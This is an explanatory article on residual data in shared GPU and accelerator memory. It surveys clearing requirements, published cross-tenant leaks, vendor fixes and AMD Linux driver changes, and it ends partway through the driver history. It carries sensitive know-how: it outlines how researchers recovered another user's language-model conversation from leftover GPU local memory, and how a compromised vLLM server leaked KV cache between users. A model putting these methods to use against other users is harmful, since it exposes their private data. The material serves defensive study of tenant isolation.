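# Clearing accelerator memory between tenants: what zeroing guarantees and what it costs

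## What stays in accelerator memory and what clearing must achieve

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the large matrix calculations that train and run neural networks. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Accelerators are expensive, so cloud companies rent the same device to many customers, one after another or several at once. Each customer is called a tenant. Computer security uses the broader term "principal" for any party whose data must stay hidden from the others, including a virtual machine, a single process or one user of a chatbot.

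When a tenant's job ends, the model weights, prompts and intermediate results it placed on the accelerator stay in memory until something overwrites them or the power goes off. This leftover data is called residual data, and later users have been able to read it on real devices. The simplest remedy is zeroing, or scrubbing, which means overwriting the memory with zeros. Some engineers think this is unnecessary and would rely on access control alone. Those who want the data erased disagree about whether the driver on the host computer, trusted hardware inside the accelerator, or the application itself should do it. Others would keep the memory encrypted and delete the key. Most of the disagreement is about the overhead of zeroing and whether anyone can show that an erasure was complete.

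### Where an accelerator keeps data

The largest store is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the DRAM inside the accelerator's package. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) lists 80 GB of HBM, 50 MB of level-2 cache and 256 KB of level-1 cache for NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022. HBM is about 1,600 times the size of the level-2 cache, so it accounts for most of the work of clearing, but designers overlook the smaller stores.

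HBM holds the model's weights and its working data. For a language model, the working data includes the KV cache, the keys and values that the model computes from a conversation and reuses for each new token. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of the H100's security features, points out that all of this has to be in plaintext while the GPU computes on it. Data that a tenant leaves in HBM is therefore normally readable without decryption.

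Caches keep copies of recently used HBM contents closer to the compute cores. Local memory is a small, fast on-chip store that the program manages itself. NVIDIA calls this shared memory and uses "local memory" for a thread's private data, which lies in DRAM. Registers hold the values that a thread is working on. Even in normal use, when a program needs more registers than the chip has, the overflow goes to the GPU's main memory. *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (Mittal, Abhinaya and colleagues, 2018) calls this "register spilling". As a result, a key that a programmer expected to stay in a register may have been written to DRAM.

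The device also has processors that tenants never program. On the H100, Gu and colleagues identify one for initialization and resource management and another for security functions. Both run firmware and use session keys to protect traffic with a tenant's virtual machine, so sensitive data can also remain in their memory.

### The life of a buffer

Suppose a tenant's program needs 2 GB of HBM for a customer's documents. It requests this memory from the driver, the privileged host software that allocates accelerator memory and submits work to the device. The driver selects free pages of HBM, records that they belong to the program, and maps the program's addresses to them in the GPU's page tables. The program then copies in the documents. Its kernels, the functions that run on the GPU, read the documents and write results to the same memory, and some of the values pass through caches, local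 memory and registers.

When the program frees the buffer, the driver deletes the page-table entries and returns the pages to its free pool. It doesn't have to overwrite the 2 GB of data to do this. Later, a second tenant asks for space, and the driver maps some of the same pages into that tenant's address space. If nobody has cleared those pages and the second tenant reads them before writing to them, it sees the documents left there.

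This separation between ownership records and contents is much older than GPUs. Hollingworth and Bisbey (1976), in *Protection Errors in Operating Systems*, divided allocation into access management and cell management, where a "cell" is any container of information. Access management creates and destroys the routes by which a process can reach a cell. Cell management takes the cell out of a free pool and later puts it back, and includes destroying the old contents. A system can remove every route correctly and still leave the old contents in place. Maurice, Neumann and colleagues tested for this problem in *Confidentiality Issues on a GPU in a Virtualized Environment*. One program wrote recognisable strings to GPU memory and freed it, and a second program then allocated memory and searched for the strings, which it found in many configurations.

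AI workloads complicate clearing because they free memory at more than one level. A program that serves a language model to many users typically holds a large region of HBM for as long as it runs and divides it among requests with its own allocator. When one user's request ends, the allocator marks its blocks as free and gives them to the next user. The same process owns the memory throughout, so clearing by the driver when the process exits does not erase the blocks between users.

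### Who could read it

Maurice and colleagues distinguish between serial and parallel adversaries. A serial adversary uses the same GPU before or after the victim and looks for traces left in its memories. A parallel adversary uses the GPU at the same time as the victim. She may access the victim's memory directly if the system manages memory badly, or infer information through a side channel, such as by timing how much her own work slows when the victim uses a shared cache.

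Zeroing defends against the serial adversary. It cannot protect data that its owner is still using, and it does not stop side channels, which expose the victim's activity without leftover contents. A neighbour who shares the device with the victim at the same time is also a serial adversary for each buffer the victim frees. The risk therefore depends on when each piece of memory passes from one tenant to another, and how they share the device determines that timing.

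| Form of sharing | What separates the tenants | When memory changes hands |
|---|---|---|
| Whole device in turn | Only one tenant has the GPU at a time | At the end of a rental |
| Time-slicing | Separate address spaces, with turns on the same cores | Registers and local memory at each switch; HBM when a tenant frees it |
| Hardware partitions | Separate cores, cache and memory for each partition | When the operator reassigns or redraws a partition |
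| Many users behind one serving process | Bookkeeping inside the serving software | Whenever a request ends and its blocks go to another |

When Maurice and colleagues ran their tests, GPU clouds usually assigned the whole device to one virtual machine, an arrangement that leaves the serial adversary as the main concern. NVIDIA's vGPU software supports time-slicing and gives each virtual machine its own address space and execution context. Wang and Oswald contrast it with the company's Multi-Process Service, which runs several programs on a GPU concurrently without isolating their address spaces, and they call that service unsuitable for systems with several tenants.

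NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), introduced with the A100, partitions the hardware so that each instance has dedicated cores, memory and cache. *PAGE404* (2026), a paper about breaking GPU isolation through page migration, cites earlier work that challenged MIG's isolation guarantees through the GPU's address-translation caches, as well as a side-channel attack on MIG's cache partitioning.

The fourth arrangement isolates users least, since all their data belongs to a single process. In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) exploited a known vulnerability to take over a server running vLLM, a widely used serving program, and altered it so that every request drew on the KV cache of the first one. When two simulated users, Alice and Bob, sent a greeting at the same moment, Bob received a reply addressed to Alice. Zeroing Alice's blocks at the end of her request would not have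 prevented this, because the leaked data was still in use rather than left over. The same bookkeeping also decides who receives her blocks next, so a server compromised in this way is no safer against leaks of leftover data.

### From object reuse to residual information protection

Penetration testers found this problem on shared computers between about 1969 and 1973. According to the National Computer Security Center's *Object Reuse Guide*, a US government commentary on the rule that followed, systems of the time typically did not clear a user's scratch space when a session ended. The next user given that memory also got its contents, often without looking for them. A curious user could collect scratch space from across the system and read it.

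The US Department of Defense set out a requirement called object reuse in its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, which appeared in 1983 and became a defence standard in December 1985. Before the system assigns storage from its free pool to a user or process, it must revoke all authorizations to the information in that storage. It must also ensure that no information an earlier user produced, even in encrypted form, is available to whoever obtains the storage next.

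The rule does not require writing zeros. The National Computer Security Center accepts clearing on free (when the old owner gives the memory up) and clearing on allocation (when the new owner receives it). It also accepts a complete overwrite with the new owner's data, or a design which ensures that the current owner "can only access what he has written". That last option matters today because supporters of access control alone can use it to claim that they meet the rule without erasing anything.

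The original requirement is no longer in force. The Department of Defense Computer Security Center's *DoD Rainbow Series* (1985), the set of coloured books that includes the criteria, has been withdrawn since 1 January 2000. The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating product security, has a similar requirement called residual information protection. The system must ensure that "any previous information content of a resource is made unavailable", either on allocation or on deallocation. A narrower grade covers only the objects listed in the product's specification, and a fuller grade covers all objects. According to the standard's notes, the aim is to make it impossible to reconstruct all or part of the old data. The notes extend the requirement to registers that processes use in turn and to regions of cache that the system reassigns without a request.

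The two definitions differ on encrypted data. A device that leaves ciphertext in memory but destroys the key seems to satisfy the Common Criteria, because nobody can reconstruct the data. On a literal reading, the same device fails the 1985 definition, which rules out leaving encrypted forms of the data for the next owner. "Unavailable" is also weaker than "erased". The Common Criteria cover irreversible deletion in a separate requirement, information retention control, which is not part of residual information protection. Residual information protection also doesn't require an audit record, so a product can comply without giving an outsider anything to check.

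### Four conditions for a deterministic guarantee

Both definitions state an aim, and something more exact is necessary to judge a particular mechanism. A deterministic guarantee is the assurance that the system clears every cell, on every path, before another principal can read it. Clearing that usually happens is not enough. The guarantee requires four conditions to hold together:

1. Coverage: the clearing reaches every cell that held the old owner's data.
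2. Order: it comes after the old owner's last write and before the new owner's first possible read.
3. No bypass: no path through the system, and no party with access to it, can skip the clearing.
4. Physical effect: the old value is gone from the cell.

Clearing tends to miss small and unfamiliar stores. The National Computer Security Center says a common error is to forget registers that are new to a product or that system programmers seldom use, such as those of a floating-point co-processor. An accelerator has many such stores. Mittal and colleagues reported in 2018 that GPUs did not let users erase some memory that held program code, constants and function arguments, so a tenant who wiped everything within reach would still have left data behind. A buffer's size can also reveal information after its contents are zeroed. Hollingworth and Bisbey observe that the size of a recycled password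 buffer puts an upper limit on the length of the password.

Memory must be cleared after the old owner's last write and before the new owner can read it. Clearing can happen too early because a GPU works asynchronously. The host queues commands without waiting for them to finish, so a kernel that is still running can write results into memory that another command has just zeroed. Clearing on free and clearing on allocation can both meet the requirement, but clearing on allocation leaves the old data in the free pool, possibly for a long time. Hollingworth and Bisbey thought this less desirable because an error elsewhere in the system could expose the data, and the National Computer Security Center asks for the pool to be protected until the memory is cleared.

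Maurice and colleagues recommend clearing memory on free to protect against an attacker with administrator's rights, who may be able to read the GPU's physical memory without going through the allocator. A routine that clears on allocation never runs for this attacker because she never allocates anything.

The same case shows why the third condition covers parties as well as paths. To check the paths, Hollingworth and Bisbey proposed finding every piece of code that adds cells to the free pool or removes them, then following each branch that leads there to see whether it destroys the cells' contents. The National Computer Security Center warns evaluators to include operations that "only" extend, shorten or move an object, because these also allocate and free memory. On an accelerator, crashes, killed jobs and device resets deserve the same scrutiny.

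Which parties count depends on whom the tenant trusts. If the tenant trusts the host's operator, a driver on the host can do the clearing. GPU confidential computing, a GPU mode that protects a tenant's data even from that operator, assumes the tenant does not trust the operator. In the threat model Gu and colleagues describe, the adversary may control the host's operating system, install different firmware on the GPU, or detach the device and give it to another virtual machine. If such an operator can switch off a clearing routine, the routine fails the third condition, however well it works when it runs.

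The requirement of physical effect rules out methods that only hide the old value. A write that stops in a cache and never reaches the DRAM leaves the old contents in the cell, and so does a scheme that gives the new owner a different cell. By convention, the requirement does not cover every physical attack. The National Computer Security Center excludes laboratory attacks on the storage medium, such as attempts to read traces from a demagnetised disk, and the threat model for NVIDIA's confidential mode excludes opening the package to probe the HBM. In practice, the requirement means nobody can recover the old value through the device's own interfaces.

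Clearing is "deterministic" here if it always happens, regardless of how long it takes. A driver that withholds every page until it is zeroed can guarantee this, even if the wait varies between allocations. A circuit that clears a block in a fixed number of clock cycles is not deterministic in this sense if a badly timed reset can make it skip the clearing. An operator who has promised customers a response time will want both guaranteed clearing and predictable timing, and needs separate evidence for each.

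### Three meanings of "cryptographically cleared"

Zeroing memory is an ordinary write that involves no secret, key or signature, so the phrase "cryptographically cleared" must refer to something else. People use it for three different things.

One is cryptographic erasure, which means destroying the key to encrypted data. The ciphertext stays in place, so this replaces the fourth condition with the claim that what remains is useless without the key. That claim holds only if the data was encrypted everywhere it was stored and no copy of the key survives.

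The phrase can also describe authentication of the clearing command, in which case the erasure itself is still plain zeroing. Gu and colleagues list memory scrubbing among the operations at risk when a hostile host can observe and alter traffic between the processor and the GPU. They also describe a security processor on the H100 that can verify data signed by the tenant's virtual machine. Signing scrub commands lets the device reject forged or altered ones, which helps with the third condition. A host that controls the link can still drop the command, so the system must also not reassign the memory until it has confirmation that the scrub took place.

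The remaining use is proof to someone else. The device may produce an attestation, a signed statement of which firmware and settings it is running. This gives a distant customer grounds to believe that the right firmware is running, but it doesn't erase anything, and whether the firmware clears every cell depends on its code. Or the device may take part in a proof of secure erasure, a protocol in which it responds to timed queries about the new contents of its memory. This protocol involves overwriting, so it acts on the memory's contents directly.

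## The case for isolation without clearing, and the leaks that tested it

The lowest-overhead way to deal with residual data is to leave it in place and keep other tenants from reaching it. Supporters of this approach argue that if a program's page tables have no entry for another tenant's pages, the program has no address at which to read them. Unlike zeroing, this protects data while its owner is computing on it. It also adds almost no overhead, because the hardware has to translate addresses anyway.

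Writing zeros uses memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast customers' programs run, so clearing can slow their work. In *CUDA Leaks*, Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani (2013) suspected that GPU makers had left memory uncleared to improve performance, at the expense of security. They studied CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running general programs on its GPUs, and could not tell from the documentation whether it zeroed released memory. In their tests, zeroing time rose in proportion to buffer size.

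The last part of the argument is that an attacker would need a good deal of luck to steal anything useful. The driver picks the pages, so someone who asks for 1 GB gets whatever memory happens to be free, with nothing to identify whose it was or what it contains. Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2016) report in *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* that earlier assessments rated the problem as low risk because the layout of data in GPU memory was undocumented. On this view, clearing takes time from every customer to prevent an unlikely theft.

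### Why an ownership check does not help

The argument fails when the driver reassigns a page to a new tenant. A page table records who may use an address now, not who wrote the data there. When the new tenant reads the page, the access check correctly passes, even if the page still holds the previous tenant's data.

Most demonstrated attacks therefore involved no break-in. Di Pietro and colleagues allowed their attacker only legitimate calls to CUDA. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), in *LeftoverLocals*, point out that reading memory before writing to it is "undefined behavior", meaning that the programming language does not define the result, but that GPUs neither check for such reads nor log them. A victim has little chance of discovering the theft. For main memory, by contrast, Zhou and colleagues note that the operating system guarantees that a process which reads before writing gets zeros.

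A stricter kind of access control could close the gap by letting each owner read only what that owner has written, as the object reuse rule allows. The system would have to record which memory words the new owner has written and block reads of the rest. Page tables are too coarse for this because they grant or refuse access to a whole page at a time. WebGPU, the interface through which web pages use a GPU, prevents these reads by initializing local memory and checking array bounds while the program runs. It therefore combines clearing with access control, and Sorensen and Khlaaf describe the overhead of the checks as significant.

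Unmapping a page when its owner frees it is worthwhile, but it only blocks the old owner's access. *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench* (2026) describes a set of tests for memory errors in GPU programs. In these tests, memory from CUDA's ordinary allocation call stayed readable through the old pointer after the program freed it. With CUDA's "managed" memory, the system removed the mapping, and the same read caused a fault. The fault doesn't show whether the contents were erased, and the next owner will access the memory through a new mapping.

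Page tables offer even less protection when one process owns every user's memory. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) reports an experiment on a language-model server of the kind people run on their own computers. The researchers planted marked strings in prompts and then took snapshots of the host's memory. They recovered nine strings immediately after the first request and the same nine after ten idle seconds. After two more requests, they recovered all sixteen strings planted by then. Once the server process had ended, they found none in the regions they examined. The experiment covered host memory rather than HBM. It demonstrates retention but not a leak between users, because another user of the server could not normally take such a snapshot.

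### Global memory that nothing cleared

Di Pietro and colleagues ran the first detailed test, using two NVIDIA cards under Linux, a Tesla C2050 from the Fermi generation and a GeForce GT 640 from the newer Kepler generation. The cards' largest memory, which NVIDIA calls global memory, was ordinary graphics DRAM, used where HBM is used now.

One process allocated four arrays of 64 KB each, filled two with known values, had the GPU copy them into the other two, and exited. A second process then allocated four arrays of the same size and read two of them without writing anything first. It recovered exactly the data the first process had left. When the second process asked for a different amount of memory, it recovered only part of the data.

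The dependence on size gives only slight support to the claim that attackers need luck, because an attacker who knows which program the victim runs can often work out how much memory it uses. Mittal and colleagues also report Patterson's observation that GPUs of the period did not randomize addresses, so repeated allocations returned the same addresses.

Di Pietro and colleagues tested this on a real program, SSLShader, a published package that speeds up encryption on GPUs. They adapted one of its test utilities to encrypt 4 KB of the *Divine Comedy* repeatedly with a fixed key, while a second process searched the memory that the utility had released. They counted an attempt as successful if it found the whole plaintext or some words of the key. On average, 30% of attempts succeeded on the Kepler card and 12% on the Fermi card.

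The search program already knew the text and parts of the key, so these rates show how often the data could be found, not how easily a stranger would recognise it. The team argued that a stranger could pick out keys because they look more random than most data. The attack recovered only the final state of a computation. The plaintext survived because this program stored it separately from the ciphertext. A program that encrypted its data in place would have left only ciphertext in that buffer.

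Zhou and colleagues dealt with both remaining objections, that the attacker cannot choose which memory she gets and that she couldn't interpret it anyway. Their attacker had an account with no special rights. She first overwrote the free GPU memory with a known pattern and then watched how much memory was free. A sudden increase meant that some program had released a large block. She then copied everything she could get, so she didn't need to choose particular pages.

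She could tell from the pattern which blocks other programs had since used. To turn those blocks back into pictures, the team used frequency analysis to find each image's width. This works because neighbouring rows of an image resemble each other, so the bytes repeat roughly once per row.

The team tested the method by writing a small program that loaded 29 photographs into GPU memory and then exited. On a single machine, they recovered all 29, including versions shrunk to 64 by 48 pixels. They then loaded the same photographs in a virtual machine, shut it down and started the attacker's virtual machine on the same GPU. They recovered 25 photographs completely and two in part, and lost two. They attributed the losses to the longer delay, which gave other activity time to overwrite the memory.

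Commercial software leaked as well, and the attack usually took seconds. The team recovered 113 image fragments from one Gmail session in Google Chrome, including the user's email address and the senders and opening words of inbox messages. Adobe Reader left legible lines of text, some from pages that were not on the screen. The image editor GIMP left almost the whole picture with certain filters.

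These cards are old and drivers have changed since, but the same kind of leak has turned up in recent software. In February 2025, AMD's *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE* announced that its Linux drivers did not sufficiently clear global memory, so a malicious process could read what another had left on the same GPU. AMD rated the flaw 6.5 out of 10 for severity and said the Linux kernel's drivers have included a fix since version 6.10. The flaw affected AMD's Radeon graphics cards and many of its processors with built-in graphics, but AMD lists its Instinct data-centre accelerators as unaffected.

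In all these cases the memory passed from one owner to the next with its contents intact, which is a failure of coverage.

### Zeroing as a side effect of error correction

Data can leak between virtual machines even when the hypervisor gives the whole GPU to one customer at a time. Maurice and colleagues tested this with two hypervisors, Xen and KVM. They wrote marked text to the GPU from one virtual machine, destroyed that machine, started another, and found the text from inside it. They also tried several kinds of reset between writing and searching, with the card's error correction on and off.

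| Action between writing and searching | Error correction off | Error correction on |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to another user | Leak | Leak if the driver stays loaded |
| Soft reboot of the machine or virtual machine | Leak | No leak |
| GPU reset with NVIDIA's utility | Leak | No leak |
| Replace the virtual machine with a new one | Leak | No leak |
| Hard reboot | No leak | No leak |

Only the hard reboot cleared the GPU's memory in every configuration. With error correction off, a GPU reset left the marked text readable. The team inferred that the GPU keeps its data for as long as it has power.

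The zeroing in the right-hand column came from error correction, which stores extra bits so that the hardware can detect and repair memory errors. On the Tesla card in these tests, loading the driver zeroed the memory only if error correction was on. Maurice and colleagues concluded that the zeroing was there to make error correction work, not to protect confidentiality. Persistence mode, which keeps the driver loaded between programs to save time, was enough to prevent the zeroing.

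This breaks the no-bypass condition. Error correction used 12.5% of the card's memory, so a customer might switch it off to get that memory back and lose the clearing without knowing it. The researchers also described how an attacker in Amazon's cloud could publish a virtual machine image with error correction disabled, wait for others to use it, and try to rent the same GPU after them. They did not attempt this because they would have had to rent many machines with no assurance of getting the right one. Amazon's security team told them that the company already dealt with such concerns before giving an instance to a customer, but gave no details that would have let them check the method. The researchers found no leak between Amazon customers.

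Their other route to the data bypassed the page tables. On a machine without virtualization, a user with administrator rights could read the card's physical memory through its hardware configuration registers. The same attempt from a virtual machine under Xen returned only meaningless values, because the hypervisor emulates those registers. Access control did stop the attack here, but the hypervisor provided it, not the GPU.

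### Local memory between one kernel and the next

Page tables matter even less for local memory, because a program running on a compute unit can use all of that unit's local memory. The next kernel to run on the unit gets the same physical cells, so an attacker doesn't need to be allocated a particular page.

Di Pietro and colleagues showed this on both of their cards. One process ran a kernel 50 times to fill local memory with known values, and a second process ran its own kernel 50 times to read the same memory. The second process recovered all the values in their original order. Its kernels had to run before the first process exited, because CUDA zeroed local memory at exit. The GPU switched between the two processes many times before either exited, so the clearing came too late and violated the order condition.

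Sorensen and Khlaaf found in 2023 that the problem was still widespread on other makes of GPU. Their test used a "writer" that filled local memory with a marker value and a "listener" that looked for it from another process. They ran it on 11 devices from seven vendors and saw the marker on GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. Google later confirmed that some Imagination GPUs had the same flaw, though the one Sorensen and Khlaaf tested had returned only zeros.

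The leak exposed a large amount of data for such a small memory. An AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT has 84 compute units with 64 KB of local memory each, about 5.5 MB in total, and the listener could read that much each time it ran. The researchers ran a language model with 7 billion parameters and about 33 layers on the same card. At one reading per layer, the leak adds up to about 181 MB per query.

They used it to reconstruct another user's conversation with the model. Most of the leaked data was pieces of large matrices, too incomplete to reproduce the computation but enough to identify which public model the victim was running, so the attacker could download its weights. The input to the model's last layer was a vector of only about 4 KB, which fit whole in local memory. Multiplying this vector by the public weights gave the next token of the answer. The reconstructed text had some missing, repeated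 and wrong words but was still easy to follow.

The attack required the victim to be using an openly available model and the attacker to be running on the same GPU at the same time. The researchers also replaced one of the serving program's matrix routines with their own, which followed common practice more closely and put the vector the attack needed in local memory. They observed the underlying leak between Docker containers and on Linux servers with several users. They thought large cloud providers were probably not exposed, because those providers tend to dedicate or partition their GPUs, but they had no conclusive evidence.

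Mesa, an open-source graphics driver, did clear local memory on AMD GPUs, but it used a separate kernel that ran after the program's own. Another user's kernel could be queued between the two and read the data before it was cleared. Sorensen and Khlaaf conclude that the GPU has to treat the computation and the wipe as a single step that no other kernel can interrupt.

### What the vendors fixed

Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024), the security company's original disclosure, dates its work with the vendors to September 2023, four months before publication. The vendors' responses differed a good deal:

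| Vendor | Status | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Fixes in the A17 and M3 chips; an older iPad Air appeared fixed; the M2 MacBook Air remained vulnerable | Early 2024 |
| Qualcomm | A firmware update for some devices; others possibly still vulnerable | Early 2024 |
| Imagination | A fix in a driver release of December 2023 | Early 2024 |
| AMD | An optional mode, off by default | February 2026 |
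| NVIDIA | Not affected, according to the company | Early 2024 |

The CERT Coordination Center, which coordinated the disclosure, also recorded no cases of the flaw on NVIDIA devices. The researchers' own evidence was one consumer card, a GeForce RTX 4070, which returned only zeros. They suggested that earlier research on leaks on NVIDIA devices may have prompted the company to deal with the problem.

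AMD sells accelerators to data centres, and its bulletin on the flaw, *GPU Memory Leaks*, describes a new operating mode that stops processes from running in parallel on the GPU and clears registers between them. The mode is off until an administrator turns it on. AMD expects machines that would otherwise run several processes at once to lose performance, and expects a smaller loss from the clearing itself. Updates began in May 2024 with one for the MI300X accelerator that protects virtual machines from each other. The equivalent for the MI210 followed in June 2025.

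The bulletin mentions clearing registers, although LeftoverLocals concerned local memory. AMD had earlier said the planned mode would clear local memory, a description that the server maker Eviden repeated in *Vulnerability in AMD (GPU Kernel)* (2025). The later wording may be loose, but a customer who needs a deterministic guarantee should ask AMD which types of memory the mode clears.

Whether the mode is on by default matters more than how it is worded, because the clearing does not happen unless the administrator has turned the mode on, and a tenant who rents part of the machine may have no way to know. The no-bypass condition applies here too, and the fix has the same weakness as the accidental zeroing that Maurice and colleagues found in 2014. There are signs of a more automatic approach. *AMD "Cleaner Shader" Coming For GFX11.0.3 GPUs To Help Ensure User/App Isolation*, from the Linux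 hardware site Phoronix, reported on AMD code that the GPU runs at the end of each workload and before the next one starts. That is the right order, but the patch enabled it for only one version of AMD's graphics hardware.

### Registers and hidden processors

A GPU can clear local memory and still leak data through its registers. In *Whispering Pixels*, Pustelnik, Sass and Seifert (2024) found GPUs from Apple, NVIDIA and Qualcomm that did not properly initialize registers before running a new program, so the new program could read values left by an earlier one. An attacker who could run code on the GPU needed no special privileges.

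The leak varied by GPU maker. Apple's and Qualcomm's GPUs did not clear registers after a program finished. On NVIDIA's, the researchers could recover only values that the earlier program had written to memory, and apparently only the most recent of those. Undocumented scheduling made it hard to know whose data a register held, and the researchers assumed that the attacker knew which neural network the victim was running. Under those conditions, they recovered pixels, intermediate data from image-recognition networks and the output of language models.

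NVIDIA therefore passed the LeftoverLocals test and failed this one in the same month, so clearing one store is weak evidence that another is cleared too. AMD was not among the three makers named in the abstract of *Whispering Pixels*, but it issued its own warning in August 2024. According to AMD's bulletin, *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, the remedy is the same optional mode, which was still off by default when AMD revised the bulletin in February 2026.

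Data can also be left behind in processors that tenants never program, including those dedicated to security. AMD (2025) disclosed that an uninitialized variable in its secure processor could give an attacker access to data left by a driver from a trusted execution environment, an area meant to be isolated from the rest of the system. AMD rated the severity as low, at 2.8 out of 10. The attack was difficult and the confidentiality loss was limited.

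### DRAM that outlasts a reset

The clearest test of whether removing access also removes data comes from field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), accelerators whose circuits the customer can configure. On some FPGA boards, that configuration includes the controller that operates the DRAM. When the customer logs out, the system resets the chip, which removes the controller, and for a while nobody can read the memory.

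In *Security Risks Due to Data Persistence in Cloud FPGA Platforms* (2024), Zhang, Madabhushi and colleagues tested AMD Alveo U280 boards in the Open Cloud Testbed, a public research cloud. They wrote 4 GB of data, logged out, and logged in again as soon as the system made the same board available. This took 17 minutes and 24 seconds on average. They then installed a new controller and read the memory.

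DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so a controller has to refresh it constantly. Without a controller the data decayed, but slowly. About 86% of individual bits were still correct. Less than 1% of 32-bit words had no errors, which is about what one would expect if bit errors were independent (0.86³² ≈ 0.8%). This would spoil an encryption key that the attacker needed to read exactly, but a photograph was still recognisable, with a purple tint and some distortion.

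This case fails the condition of physical effect, because the reset removed every route to the data but left most of the charge in the cells. It is also a reason not to rely on time or a loss of refresh to erase data. Zhang and colleagues note that the result would be worse if several tenants shared a board, because the controller would keep running for the others and would refresh the departed tenant's data along with theirs. The next user of that memory could then read all of it.

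The measurements are for DDR4 memory, so the decay times may not apply to HBM. Not all cloud providers have this problem, either. The researchers note that Amazon's FPGA service clears the DRAM explicitly. The standard software for the boards they tested leaves clearing to the user.

### When the page tables fail too

The argument so far assumes that page tables protect live data. The earliest exception is the third experiment in *CUDA Leaks*, which exploited register spilling, the overflow of registers into the GPU's main memory. On the Kepler card, the system sometimes placed this overflow in memory that belonged to another process, and the attacker could read the contents while the victim was still using them. Over 10,000 rounds, the number of exposed locations rose steadily to about 320,000. The attacker could not alter the exposed memory; her attempts to write to it never changed a result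 in 1,000 runs of a hashing program. Di Pietro and colleagues could not reproduce the leak on the Fermi card and attributed it to a bug. Zeroing on free would not have prevented the leak, because the victim had not freed the memory.

A more recent attack, *GPUBreach* (2026), deliberately corrupts the page tables using Rowhammer, a technique in which repeated access to some rows of DRAM flips bits in neighbouring rows. This gave the attacker read and write access to all of a GPU's memory, which was enough to steal private keys from NVIDIA's library for post-quantum cryptography and model weights from a running language-model server. *PAGE404* describes a weaker exposure on NVIDIA's GH200 systems, where one tenant can observe side effects when the system moves another tenant's memory between processor and GPU. Neither the attack nor this exposure depends on leftover data.

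*GPUBreach* suggests that clearing is useful even against an attacker who can read live memory. The keys stayed on the GPU for less than a millisecond before the victim's program freed the memory, while copying the entire memory took more than ten seconds. The attacker had filled the memory with a pattern beforehand, and after the victim ran, she found about 100 pages that now held zeros, presumably because the driver had cleared them. She therefore had to work out where the keys would appear and read them in time, which she managed to do. If nothing cleared a model's weights or a long conversation, she could read them at any later time.

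## The case for clearing by the driver

In most of the global-memory leaks described above, a driver gave pages to a new owner without clearing them, so the driver is the obvious place to fix them. Because it handles every allocation and free, it can already identify which pages are changing owners. It doesn't have to search for leftover data or determine whether any of it is sensitive.

Clearing in the driver also needs no new hardware. GPUs already have copy engines, which move or fill memory without using the compute cores, and a driver can queue a fill on one much as it would queue a copy. A software update can add this to accelerators already running in data centres, whereas a hardware change helps only those who buy the next model.

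The driver can also clear memory while nobody is waiting for it. When a program frees a buffer, the driver can let the program continue, have a copy engine zero the pages, and keep them out of the free pool until the zeroing finishes. A tenant who arrives after that gets clean memory immediately, though the zeroing still takes bandwidth from whatever else is running.

Linux graphics drivers are a good test of this argument because their developers work in public and record their reasons for each change. AMD's driver is the most instructive. Since 2019, its developers have moved the clearing from when memory is allocated to when it is freed, and have extended, optimised and fixed it. Most of the fixes concerned the driver's records of what it had cleared.

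### On free or on allocation

If the driver clears pages just before it hands them over, the new owner sees zeros, whether the old contents came from another tenant, a crashed program, firmware or the driver itself.

The objection is that old data stays in the free pool until someone needs the pages. An attacker who bypasses the allocator, like the administrator in Maurice and colleagues' attack or the attacker in *GPUBreach*, can read it there. The same objection applies to a driver that clears memory in only some of its allocation paths.

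Clearing on free shortens that exposure, but it requires every user of the memory to take part. If one component returns its pages without clearing them, the next owner can read what that component left, even if the driver clears all the other pages.

| Situation | Clearing on free only | Clearing on allocation only |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reads free memory without allocating it | Protects once the wipe is done | No protection |
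| One component frees its pages uncleared | Leaks to the next owner | Protects |
| The machine restarts before the owner frees its memory | Old data may survive | Protects |
| Firmware writes to pages in the free pool | Leaks to the next owner | Protects |
| The new owner needs memory quickly | Little or no wait if the wipe is done | Waits for the clearing |

A driver can clear memory both on allocation and on release. When AMD proposed to clear all graphics memory on allocation, Dänzer, in *drm/amdgpu*, asked whether the driver could then stop wiping on release, and whether an ordinary program could still reach uncleared memory. It could not, if the clearing on allocation had no gaps. The reasons to keep the wipe on release are that there may be gaps and that some attackers have more than ordinary access. Dänzer also agreed that reboots call for clearing on allocation. A machine that restarts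 may never run the code that wipes on release, and Maurice and colleagues had found data that survived a soft reboot.

### AMD's switch to wiping on release

Developers of AMD's Linux driver, amdgpu, label their changes *drm/amdgpu*, after the driver and the kernel's graphics subsystem, the Direct Rendering Manager. Programs can request device memory from amdgpu through two interfaces. Graphics programs use GEM, and compute programs, including AI software built on AMD's own platform, use KFD.

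Until 2019 the driver cleared compute memory on allocation. An AMD engineer's change, *drm/amdgpu* (Kuehling, 2019), ended this for two reasons. Clearing memory while a program waited for it carried "a significant performance penalty", and it was ineffective because the system could reuse the memory in other ways without clearing it. The next compute program could not read the old data, because its allocation would trigger a clear, but a graphics program could receive the same pages through a different interface with the data still in them.

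On compute buffers, the change replaced the flag meaning "clear this before handing it over" with one meaning "wipe this when its owner releases it".

A companion change by Kuehling (2019) added the wiping. When a program releases a marked buffer, the driver queues a fill and attaches a fence to the buffer, which is a marker that signals when a queued operation has finished. The driver deletes the buffer only after the fence signals, so the pages cannot go to anyone else while they still hold old data. This meets the order condition without making the departing program wait.

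If the driver runs short of device memory, it can move a buffer elsewhere, leaving a copy in the old pages. Kuehling's code also overwrites those pages before the driver reuses them.

At first the driver filled memory with a fixed non-zero value, called poison, because a recognisable pattern helps programmers find code that uses memory after releasing it. Any fixed value erases the old data as effectively as zeros do.

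The 2019 code had two weaknesses. If the driver could not queue the fill, it logged a warning and released the buffer anyway. The driver also wiped only buffers that carried the new flag. Compute programs' data was now safe from later graphics programs, but a compute program could receive pages that another part of the system had freed without wiping. Kuehling's change had removed the protection against this, so nothing cleared those pages when they were allocated.

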